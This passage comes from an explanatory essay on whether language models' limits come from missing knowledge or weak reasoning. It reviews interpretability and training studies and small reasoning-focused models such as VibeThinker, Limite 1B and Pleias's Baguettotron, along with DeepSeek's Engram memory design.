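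Part of the drop may have little to do with reasoning. The two GPT-OSS models lost about as much on questions that only required finding a fact as they did on reasoning questions, which suggests that unfamiliar names make a text harder to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning and only 3.1 on finding facts, so familiarity seems to have helped it more with reasoning. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its scores on both kinds of document, but the gap between them remained.

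People might well show the same pattern. Someone who knows roughly when the Moon landing happened can notice that they have misread a date in a text about Apollo, but they can't do that with an invented space programme. Using knowledge as a check is part of reasoning well. No people took the test, so it can't show whether models depend on familiarity more than people do.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

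A model can also fail on a problem because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, tried to distinguish this from lacking the knowledge. They gave models pairs of similar patents and asked whether both described the same invention. The right answer was always no, because the US patent office had granted them separately. In one pair, both patents describe wireless devices that report back only when they fail to decode a message, but only the first includes telling the device how many times the message will be repeated. Three versions of Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion parameters, failed to tell these two patents apart.

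The main experiment tested the 8-billion-parameter version of the model on 5,000 pairs of computing patents. At first the model wrongly judged the two patents to be the same in about 70% of the pairs. The researchers then had it write up to six questions per patent about background knowledge that would help a reader, such as what a component does. They asked it to judge the pairs again in three conditions: with only the questions added, with its own answers to them, and with answers it based on passages from scientific papers.

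The questions alone helped a little, and the model's own answers helped much more. Answers from the papers helped most, but the extra gain was smaller than the gain from the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from the model not using knowledge it had.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Because the patents in every pair were different, anything that made the model more inclined to say "different" would look like better understanding. Attaching separate notes to each patent could do that even if the notes were useless. One of the other models, Mistral 7B, showed a similar kind of bias, tending to answer yes whether it was asked if two patents were the same or if they were different. The researchers could have checked whether the model was only saying "different" more often by adding the same kind of notes to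 pairs that described one invention in different words. They did test rewritten patents, but with worked examples in the prompt instead of notes. The examples helped the model recognise rewritten patents but did almost nothing to help it tell similar ones apart.

The versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters made fewer mistakes on questions from a model with 1 billion parameters than on questions from much larger models. The small model asked more basic questions. Of its questions, 68% contained "what is" or "what are", compared with 44% of those from the largest model. The larger models' questions may have been too difficult for the two Llama versions.

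If models often fail because they don't use what they know, that is another answer to Patel's question. A model might know two facts and be able to reason about them once they are side by side, yet never bring them together. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can usually use what they have learned, but Scott Alexander's example of "happy" and "perhaps" is a reminder that they often don't. Current reasoning models may have less of this problem because they can write out what they know about a question before answering.

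### Predicting orbits without finding the law of gravity

The orbit experiment tested whether a model that predicts well has discovered why its predictions work. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of data, which contained no text, only the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planet positions in solar systems it had not seen.

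The researchers, from Harvard and MIT, then trained it further to give the strength of the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. To see what rule the model was following, they used a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, with no distance in it at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the search itself worked.

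The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* presented this result as the answer to Patel's question, although it also noted that the largest language models have about 10,000 times as many parameters as the model tested. But size may not be the main problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way the model received its data. The original experiment had split each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so the model started with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, it represented space so roughly that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

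Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that the models learned to cope with small errors. A model that could see 100 earlier positions learned the size and shape of each ellipse, much as Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton. A model that could see only the last two positions learned the force instead. The reason is that, over a short time t,

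next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × t²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict the motion more accurately from two positions, the model has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force.

The model that learned ellipses made the more accurate predictions because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, so learning ellipses was a good solution to the task even though it explained less. The follow-up doesn't show that a model can discover physics unaided, because the researchers knew which restriction would favour Newton's account and knew what to look for when they found the force inside the model. They also did not show that the model would use this force on a new task.

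The experiment supports only the conclusion that a learner can predict new cases very accurately without having found the law behind them. This is different from memorisation, because the solar systems were new to the model. People can also predict accurately before they find the underlying law. Kepler published his first two laws of planetary motion in 1609, and Newton did not publish his law of gravity until 1687. Newton also had evidence from the Moon's motion and from falling objects, while the model had only orbits.

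Large language models, by contrast, have read Newton's law and need only recognise when it applies. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The researchers told them that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers they had to predict were forces. Most of the results were poor. The experiment asked the models only for the forces, although The Algorithmic Bridge says that they predicted the orbits accurately.

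This small test is more relevant to Patel's question than the main experiment, because the models had the necessary fact and failed to use it. A physicist would probably have tried an inverse-square law early, although writing out 450 predictions without a calculator would have been tedious. The test is weak evidence about current models, because it covered only five solar systems and all three models date from 2025.

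## Studies of where models keep facts and procedures

The four-step argument treats knowledge and reasoning as separate, so that a model could have plenty of one and hardly any of the other. If they are separate, they may depend on different parts of the model. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can test this by removing some parameters and seeing which abilities suffer. They can also estimate which training documents an answer depends on.

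### Splitting a model by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to find the parameters a model uses to recite memorised text. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models. Their method relies on curvature, which describes how sharply a model's error rises when its parameters change. Once training has brought the error to a low point, a small change of size d raises it by roughly

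½ × c × d²

where c is the curvature in the direction of the change. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many parameters at once. If the curvature is close to zero, even a fairly large change does little damage.

For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a slight change along them is enough to spoil exact recall. These directions can look flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for one memorised sentence and zero for 999 other texts, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.05 and 1. The second direction might belong to a mechanism the model uses for nearly every text, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Memorised text should therefore depend on directions with low average curvature, and shared mechanisms on directions where the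 average is higher.

Merullo and colleagues split up the model's weight matrices, which are tables of parameters that turn one list of numbers into another. They did this in four steps:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each matrix, they recorded the numbers going in and how the error would respond to small changes in the numbers coming out.
2. They found the main patterns in each set of records and measured how strong each pattern was.
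3. They rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern. Multiplying the strengths of the two patterns gives an estimate of the component's curvature.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers edited only three of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which they chose by testing where the edit worked best. Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could recite 3.4%. It could still complete 16% of a set of famous quotations that were not used to choose the settings. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 19 equally likely choices to about 23.

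| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and school mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

When the model lost nearly all its ability to recite text, it also lost some of its facts, but it could still use facts it was given, and its logic scores barely changed. This is good evidence that a model's ability to reason doesn't consist of reciting text.

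The scores above 100% are weaker evidence that memory had been holding the model back. In one example of an improvement, the model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The original model answered True and the edited one correctly answered False, but both had wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The error happened not to change the edited model's answer. Some of the logic tests also have only two possible answers, so a model can keep much of its score by guessing.

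### Why arithmetic suffered

The edited model could still choose the right steps but had become worse at addition, as one test problem shows. In it, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and worked out each number correctly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

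A model of this size may have memorised many sums, which Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares to people's use of multiplication tables. Or it may have a method for exact addition that few training texts require, in which case the method's average curvature would also be low. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

If the second possibility is right, curvature may measure how widely the model uses a component, whatever the component does. The results for facts fit this. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The edit may also have damaged a rarely used method. A proof technique that appears in only a few papers would probably be at risk too, even though using it would count as reasoning.

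Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked the idea in small networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise, whose arbitrary labels it could only memorise. When they kept only the 45 most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. No such cut in the last layer separated performance on the two kinds of image. In a related test with wrong labels, the separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature.

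Another of their experiments gives some support to Karpathy's complaint. They trained a small network, similar to a language model, to infer a hidden rule from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new case. It first became good at inferring new rules, then got worse as it memorised the limited set of rules in its training data. Removing low-curvature components from one part of the network recovered about half of the lost ability. Memorisation had interfered with learning from a prompt here, but this network was trained on the same few rules over and over.

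### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked where a model's answers come from. The direct test would be to remove one document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer became less likely. Since nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, they estimated the effect with a measure called an influence function:

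influence ≈ gₐ · H⁻¹ · g_d

Here g_d is the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters, and gₐ is the direction that would make the answer more likely. If the two point the same way, training on the document made the answer more likely. H is a table of the loss's curvature in every direction, and its inverse gives more weight to flat directions, in which training can move the parameters further.

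The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered wrongly, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked the model to do simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line through two points or, for the larger model, solve an equation. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

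For the smaller model, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The researchers found some of the arithmetic steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, so their absence from the top 500 wasn't simply because the documents lacked them.

The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. One was a short JavaScript program that finds the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, a pattern mostly absent among factual questions. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual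 ones. This is what one would expect if the models had learned a general method from many examples.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models may have copied their reasoning from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums, and the overlap between questions with different numbers is hard to explain that way. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, which fits less well with the other results but may be noise.

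The measure itself is also in doubt, because its formula assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, which rarely happens with large models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested the measure by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. The paper also cites earlier work in which an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that state a fact. So a highly ranked document is a clue to where an answer came from, and the overall patterns in the Cohere models are more reliable than any single match.

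### A direction that separates recall from reasoning

Other researchers have looked at a model's internal activity, the thousands of numbers it calculates at each layer as it reads a question. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the activity for questions that mainly needed reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that mainly needed recall. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, and a question's position along it largely showed whether it was a reasoning or a recall question. Programming problems fell near the middle.

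They then added some of this difference to a model's activity while it answered. Google's Gemma 2 rose from 29% to 45% on the reasoning questions in a broad academic test, but gains on school word problems were only 1 to 4 percentage points. Shifting the activity the other way improved recall, raising Gemma 2's score on the factual questions in the same test from 38% to 50%. The researchers had to know in advance whether a question called for reasoning or recall, so the method as it stands cannot determine when a model should reason.

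One of their examples shows how unclear the distinction between recall and reasoning can be. The question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave with speed v. The model reasoned its way to v/4. When pushed towards recall, it correctly said that the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency. Its mistake was using a formula when it needed a fact, but a physicist could also reach the right answer by reasoning that wavelength shrinks as frequency rises.

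In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculated the direction once and then used it throughout reinforcement learning to reward varied attempts that appeared to involve reasoning. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way scored 68.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 64.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 67.0% with the best rival method.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same, using a version of Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion parameters, 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy. But a simple program that used only which words each question contained reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect differences in vocabulary.

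Nabi then examined a version of the model that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning. A single direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, but it had turned by about 63 degrees on average. A direction found before reinforcement learning may therefore be a poor guide to the model afterwards. Nabi didn't try steering either model, so the result doesn't show why steering helped in the earlier experiments. Hong and colleagues had also included science questions and questions in Chinese, so vocabulary is less likely to explain their whole result.

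### Memorised exceptions

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can look up a memorised answer without working anything out, as it could if recall and reasoning were separate systems. The researchers trained a small model on 40,000 addition problems, 5% of which had wrong answers. For example, the model might see 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the correct sum is 5485. It could reproduce the wrong answers only by memorising them.

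The model first learned to add. For a while it gave correct answers even to the problems whose training answers were wrong, and it learned the wrong answers later. Even then, it partly worked out the correct sum. The researchers converted the activity in its middle layers into a guess at the first digit of the answer. For the memorised problems, the guess matched the correct sum about half the time and the memorised answer about a tenth of the time. By the last layer, the memorised answer had replaced the correct one.

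They saw how this happened in individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. It should have responded strongly to 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564, but the training data gave the answer as 6108. After the model memorised this wrong answer, the neuron's response to the problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed much the same. The model had stored the exception as a small adjustment to its method for adding.

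A second task required combining two facts. To name the crush of Adam's mentor, the model had to work out that the mentor is Drew and then recall Drew's crush. When the researchers erased the information about Drew from the model's activity, the model also became worse at giving memorised wrong answers, although it could in principle have stored those without reference to Drew.

The experiments used tiny models that answered without writing out any steps, and unlike false sums, ordinary facts are not exceptions to a rule. Still, the results show that memory can depend on a general method, and when it does, damaging the method would damage the memory too. It may not always be possible to remove one without harming the other.

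### Comparing more models and tests

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 open models, from 2 billion to more than 30 billion parameters, on 24 tests, and studied the internal activity of three of the smaller ones more closely. In multiple-choice questions about science, a simple classifier could often identify the correct option from a model's activity before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5, the classifier beat a fixed guess by 69 percentage points on one science test but by only 11 on a mathematics test. In the other two models, it did little better than the fixed guess on the reasoning tests.

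So a model often seems to have a fact ready before it starts to answer, but has to work out the solution to a reasoning problem as it writes. This is consistent with the finding that asking the models to write out their steps raised the reasoning scores of 14 models but the knowledge scores of only nine. Knowledge scores also rose more steadily with model size than reasoning scores did, much as Li found with obscure facts.

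Much of the variation in early-layer activity between tests disappeared when every question ended with the same word. With or without that change, the activity did not differ reliably between knowledge and reasoning tests. A question's format can easily affect measurements of internal activity taken at its end. The experiments also looked only for associations and did not change the activity to see what it did.

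### Methods as a kind of knowledge

These studies suggest that the difference between facts and methods is real but gradual. Recalling a chief executive's name and judging a logical argument use partly different mechanisms, and arithmetic seems to share some with each. The slope questions matter most to the four-step argument. A model that applies the slope formula to new numbers is reasoning, because it reaches an answer it hasn't stored by steps that work on any line. But it learned those steps from documents that contained them, so much of what looks like reasoning in these models is stored procedure.

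The same is true of people. The pupil who completes the square learned the method in class, and the physics students who sorted problems by conservation laws had spent years learning those laws. If a model falls short of a researcher, it may lack certain kinds of knowledge, such as how to choose a promising problem or when to give up on an approach. Published papers are a poor source of this knowledge because they mostly describe what worked. On this view, the question of whether a model lacks knowledge or reasoning is partly about which kinds of knowledge it has.

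The study by Ruis and colleagues does not show that reasoning is only stored procedure, because each of its problems needed just one familiar method. A research problem may need several methods that nobody has combined before, and finding the combination could take an ability that no document supplies and that the study did not test.

### What outsiders can't test

None of this work shows how the leading models are organised. Measuring curvature requires a model's parameters, and tracing influence also requires its training data. The companies with the strongest models publish neither, though they could do the work themselves. A 2023 study by Roger Grosse and others, which Ruis and colleagues built on, traced influence in models of up to about 50 billion parameters and found that larger models drew on documents with a more abstract connection to the answer. If that trend continues, the leading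 models, which are many times larger, may depend even less on close matches in their training text, but this is a guess.

The leading models have also had far more reinforcement learning than the models in most of these studies. Nabi found that such training can rearrange a model's internal activity. Ruis and colleagues looked only at the influence of pretraining, and a method that a model learned through its own attempts at problems might not trace back to any document.

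Outsiders can still experiment with what a closed model writes. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often recalled a fact after listing related ones. Giving it those related facts helped even when its reasoning was switched off. Recall and reasoning therefore seem to work together in at least one closed model, but outsiders can't tell from its text whether they use the same parameters.

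## Attempts to build models that reason well and know little

If reasoning needs little stored knowledge, it should be possible to build a model that reasons well and knows little. In July 2024, about a year before he introduced the name "cognitive core", Karpathy described how someone might do this in a post that Willison (2024) quotes. He compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which a model has to recite arbitrary passages from the internet. He called this wasteful but saw no easy way round it, because examples of thinking in the training text are "entangled" with facts. For instance, a forum answer about a crashing program shows how to track down a fault but also contains the names of that program's files, and the model has to learn to predict both.

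Karpathy concluded that models would have to grow before they could shrink. A large model could rewrite the training text to show the thinking more clearly, the next model could learn from that text and improve it further, and so on until developers had a "perfect training set". He expected that even GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, would become a strong model if trained on it, though it might not remember all of its chemistry.

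In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy guessed that a good cognitive core would need about a billion parameters. It would recognise when it lacked a fact and look it up. He thought it should still know a basic curriculum, because a model that has to look up everything can't reason internally. Patel thought the core might be far smaller. He pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion parameters, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he said had more than a trillion.

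The proposal claims that memorised knowledge both increases the compute a model needs and harms its reasoning. The first claim is easy to accept, since a model uses many of its parameters for every token it writes, and reasoning models write a great many tokens. One argument for the second is that, in reinforcement learning, a model that has memorised an answer can earn the reward without practising the steps needed to work it out. But developers can also prevent this by writing new problems, without making the model forget anything.

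### The case against a cognitive core

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that the hypothesis would turn out to be wrong. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he accepts that carrying less information saves computation, but he thinks that "knowledge and access to diverse context is integral to thinking". He expects that a version of himself who was just as clever in the abstract but knew much less would in practice be "kind of dumb". If knowledge does hinder a model, he thinks the problem is how the model uses it.

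He also doubts that a poor memory is an advantage. Star athletes can often recall every detail of old games, and he could once recall whole tournaments of the card game Magic. He concedes that people with exceptional memories sometimes struggle to pick out what matters, so more memory may stop helping at some point.

Karpathy complained that most pages in a typical training set are junk. Mowshowitz replied that junk is easy to filter out, so the companies that keep it must be getting something from it, although he wasn't sure. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, junk cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20, which suggests that keeping it can harm a model.

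Karpathy would keep some knowledge in the model and Mowshowitz would accept a small model for simple jobs, so their views partly overlap. They disagree about how much a model needs to know to think well about an unfamiliar subject.

### The small models

Several teams have now built models of about the size Karpathy suggested, or smaller. The table compares them with Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025.

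| Model | Parameters | Training data | Knowledge score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model (Samsung, 2025) | 7 million | puzzles of a single kind, in many altered copies | none, as it has no language | 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Baguettotron-600M (Pleias, 2026) | 0.6 billion | 158 billion tokens of synthetic text | 24% on TriviaQA, 2% on SimpleQA | 45% on NuclearQA |
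| Limite 1B (Paradigma, 2026) | 1 billion | 237 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, then another model's solutions | not tested | 94.0% on AIME 2026 |
| Phi-1.5 (Microsoft, 2023) | 1.3 billion | 30 billion tokens, mostly synthetic textbooks | 38% on MMLU | 40% on GSM8K |
| VibeThinker-1.5B (Weibo, 2025) | 1.5 billion | a pretrained mathematics model, then worked solutions | 47% on GPQA | 70.9% on AIME 2026 |
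| VibeThinker-3B (Weibo, 2026) | 3 billion | a pretrained coding model, then worked solutions | 70.2% on GPQA | 94.3% on AIME 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, 2025) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 91.9% on GPQA | 91.7% on AIME 2026 |

TriviaQA and SimpleQA consist of factual questions. MMLU has four-option questions on school and university subjects, and GPQA has four-option questions on graduate-level science. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and NuclearQA covers nuclear science. No test in the table measures only knowledge or only reasoning, since a GPQA question often takes several steps of reasoning and an AIME problem requires knowing some theorems.

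Phi-1.5 was the forerunner of these models. According to Vintage Data's *Synthetic Pretraining*, Microsoft reported that it matched models ten times its size on tests of common-sense reasoning, though it was trained on less than a tenth as much data. Later Phi models again included selected web pages, partly because generating textbooks with a single method produced text that was too uniform.

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest contrast between reasoning and knowledge scores. Its model slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro on the AIME but was more than 20 points behind on GPQA. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning compresses well because the same few operations, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, work on many problems, while facts compress badly because each one takes up its own space. This agrees with Li's finding that newer models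 of a given size reason better but have no more knowledge of obscure facts.

Extra thinking also helped much more with mathematics. The team had the model attempt each problem 32 times, list five key claims from each attempt and try to refute them, then choose the answer whose claims held up best. This removed more than half of its errors on HMMT 2025, a harder school competition, but only about a tenth of its errors on GPQA, since a model can't usually recover a missing fact by checking its work.

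Size explains only part of the GPQA gap. Qwen3.5-4B has only a third more parameters than VibeThinker-3B, yet it scored 6 points higher on GPQA and 10 points lower on the AIME. So some of the contrast comes from what each team trained its model on.

The high scores also don't seem to come mainly from contamination. Xu and colleagues tested the model on 32 new programming problems from contests on the website LeetCode in April and May 2026. VibeThinker-3B succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. Contest problems tend to reuse familiar techniques, so this is good evidence that the model can apply methods to new cases, but weaker evidence that it can find new methods.

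#### A billion parameters for mathematics

Limite 1B is the closest model yet to Karpathy's prediction, at least in mathematics. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) report in *Limite 1B* that it scores 94% on the AIME, though it is smaller than the largest GPT-2. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 2 to 4 billion bits, only two to four times Landauer's estimate for a person. That has to include its English and its methods for solving equations, so its scores can't come from a vast store of memorised answers.

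The model's reasoning ability comes with a large trade-off. When asked what photosynthesis is, it wrote that a cell divides into two cells, which can each divide again. Prignano and colleagues chose this example to show that the model misunderstands requests outside mathematics, but they didn't test its general knowledge. It has also had little training in following instructions, so its answers may somewhat understate its knowledge. Either way, it falls far short of Karpathy's core, which would detect when it lacked an answer and look it up.

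The AIME has also become too easy for the best models, so it no longer distinguishes between them. GLM 5.2, with 753 billion parameters, scored 99.2% on it. On the Apex Shortlist, a set of harder competition problems, GLM 5.2 scored 68%, Gemini 3 Pro 66% and Limite 51%. These problems need little specialised knowledge, so large models seem to have some advantage in reasoning too.

### What the small models learned from large ones

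Karpathy expected any good small model to have learned from a bigger one, and these did. Weibo's team had "strong teacher models" write several solutions to each training problem and kept those that passed checks. VibeThinker-3B then served as Limite's teacher and generated 5.5 million solutions, about 26 billion tokens in total. At each position in a solution, Limite was trained to match the probabilities its teacher gave to the 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the solution alone because they show which other tokens were also likely.

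Most of Limite's skill appeared at this stage. The model solved at most 17% of the AIME 2026 problems before it and 82% afterwards. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the earlier version could write only about 8,000 tokens per answer and the later one about 61,000. But reinforcement learning and further training with other models as teachers added only another 12 percentage points.

Prignano and colleagues estimate that models with scores similar to Limite's took 10 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. Their figure for Limite leaves out the computation used for reinforcement learning and for creating its teacher.

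Reasoning that a small model learned from a larger one is still real reasoning. If a model with a billion parameters can solve new competition problems, then solving them takes no more stored information than a billion parameters can hold. But its success doesn't show that anyone could have found those parameters without first building a system that knew far more. Chollet drew the same distinction between a learning procedure and the program it produces.

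Limite may retain little more knowledge than a person does, but it saw about 1,200 times as much text in pretraining as a person takes in by adulthood. A student reading ten worked solutions a day would need 1,500 years to read the ones Limite got from its teacher model.

#### Models for a single kind of puzzle

Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model avoids the problem of learning from large models because it starts from random parameters and is trained only on puzzles. It stores a draft answer and working notes as lists of numbers, and repeatedly runs the same small network over them to improve the draft. After training on 1,000 hard Sudokus and altered copies of them, it solved 87% of a much larger set of new ones. It also scored higher on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles than many large language models of the time.

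This shows that repeated computation can substitute for size on some multi-step problems. But each version of the network handles only one kind of puzzle, so the Sudoku version can't solve a maze. A person who learns Sudoku can already read the instructions for the next puzzle. Much of what the network lacks is knowledge of which tasks exist and how people describe them.

Narrow networks can still be useful in research. In *PatternBoost* (2024), François Charton and three mathematicians trained small networks from scratch on examples of mathematical objects, such as graphs with many edges and no triangles. The networks generated new objects, an ordinary search program improved them, and the best became the next training set. One run produced a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years. The networks' only mathematical knowledge came from their examples, but the mathematicians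 had picked the conjecture, decided how to write the objects down and supplied a formula for scoring them.

#### Choosing what a model knows

The French company Pleias has tried to control which facts a model learns. Langlais and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Training*, started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had smaller language models turn them into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. They also generated variations of about 3,000 arithmetic problems by changing the numbers. In a fifth of the examples made for learning facts, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt.

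Baguettotron-600M, which was trained on synthetic text, averaged 42% on 22 multiple-choice tests. Two models with the same design and amount of training, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, got 25 or 26%, about what guessing would give. Baguettotron had an advantage in this comparison, because the synthetic text contained many questions in the style of the tests, and the other models saw such questions only in a short final stage.

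Langlais and colleagues also trained the model on the same questions and answers without the reasoning. Without it, the model's multiple-choice average hardly changed, but its NuclearQA score fell from 45% to 35%. Its recall of facts stayed about the same overall. This fits the idea that a model learns reasoning and facts from different parts of the text, although each version was trained only once.

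The most promising result for Karpathy's proposal is that a larger Pleias model declined to answer questions on 67% of subjects that weren't in its source articles, compared with about 20% of those that were. OLMoE, a model trained on web text that uses about the same number of parameters per token, declined on only 7% of the subjects missing from those articles, but its training data probably covered many of them, so it had less reason to decline. When the Pleias model did answer questions on the missing subjects, only 62% of its checkable claims were right, compared with 82% for subjects in the articles.

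These models are small, and the company's launch post, *SYNTH* (2025), acknowledged that synthetic text alone would not yet be enough to build a "gpt-5 at home".

### When a few hundred examples are enough

Another group of experiments tests how little additional training a large pretrained model needs to reason well. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 817 carefully chosen problems with long solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 17% to 57%. Earlier attempts had used a hundred times as many examples and scored lower.

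Ye and colleagues argued that pretraining had already taught the model the necessary mathematics, and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge at length. To test this, they gave the same examples to Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with weaker pretraining. It reached only about 10%.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shows that adjusting as few as 13 numbers can improve a pretrained model's mathematics. At 16 bits each, these numbers hold 208 bits, too few to store the solution to even one problem. The training must therefore have brought out an ability the model already had. Prignano and colleagues similarly think the reinforcement learning in their own work mostly strengthens what a model can already do.

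Qwen2.5 knew more than its predecessor and improved more, but this is not clear evidence against the cognitive core, because "knowledge" in *LIMO* covers methods as well as facts, and the two models differed in both. Qwen2.5's pretraining included far more mathematics, some of it written by other models, and no one removed facts from the model to see whether the 817 examples would still work. The 2024 AIME also took place several months before Qwen2.5 was released, so some of the exam's problems may have been in the training text.

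The results imply that a model gets most of its reasoning ability, as well as its facts, from pretraining rather than from later training. Karpathy assumes this when he talks about entanglement.

### Putting facts in a separate store

If facts and methods are hard to separate in the training text, a developer can instead give facts their own place in the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes such a design, called Engram. An ordinary model has no lookup table, so when it processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", it needs several layers of calculation to work out that the words refer to one person. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to find an entry in a very large table and adds that entry to the model's internal activity. If the entry doesn't fit the context, another part of the model reduces its effect.

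The researchers then tested ways to divide a fixed number of parameters between this table and the model's "experts", blocks of parameters that the model uses only for some tokens. The model did best with about 20 to 25% of these parameters in the table, and worse when the table got a larger share or the experts got everything.

A 27-billion-parameter model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU than a model of the same size without it, 5 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 2.4 points higher on competition mathematics. According to DeepSeek, the model improved because looking up common phrases frees its early layers for other work. When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but more than 80% on reading comprehension, which means many of its facts were stored in the table.

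Engram supports Karpathy's view that storing facts takes up capacity that a model could use for reasoning. It does not support his suggestion that models would be better off with fewer facts, since the improved model had more knowledge. Engram also separates knowledge from reasoning only roughly, because its table works on short phrases and the rest of the model still stores plenty of knowledge.

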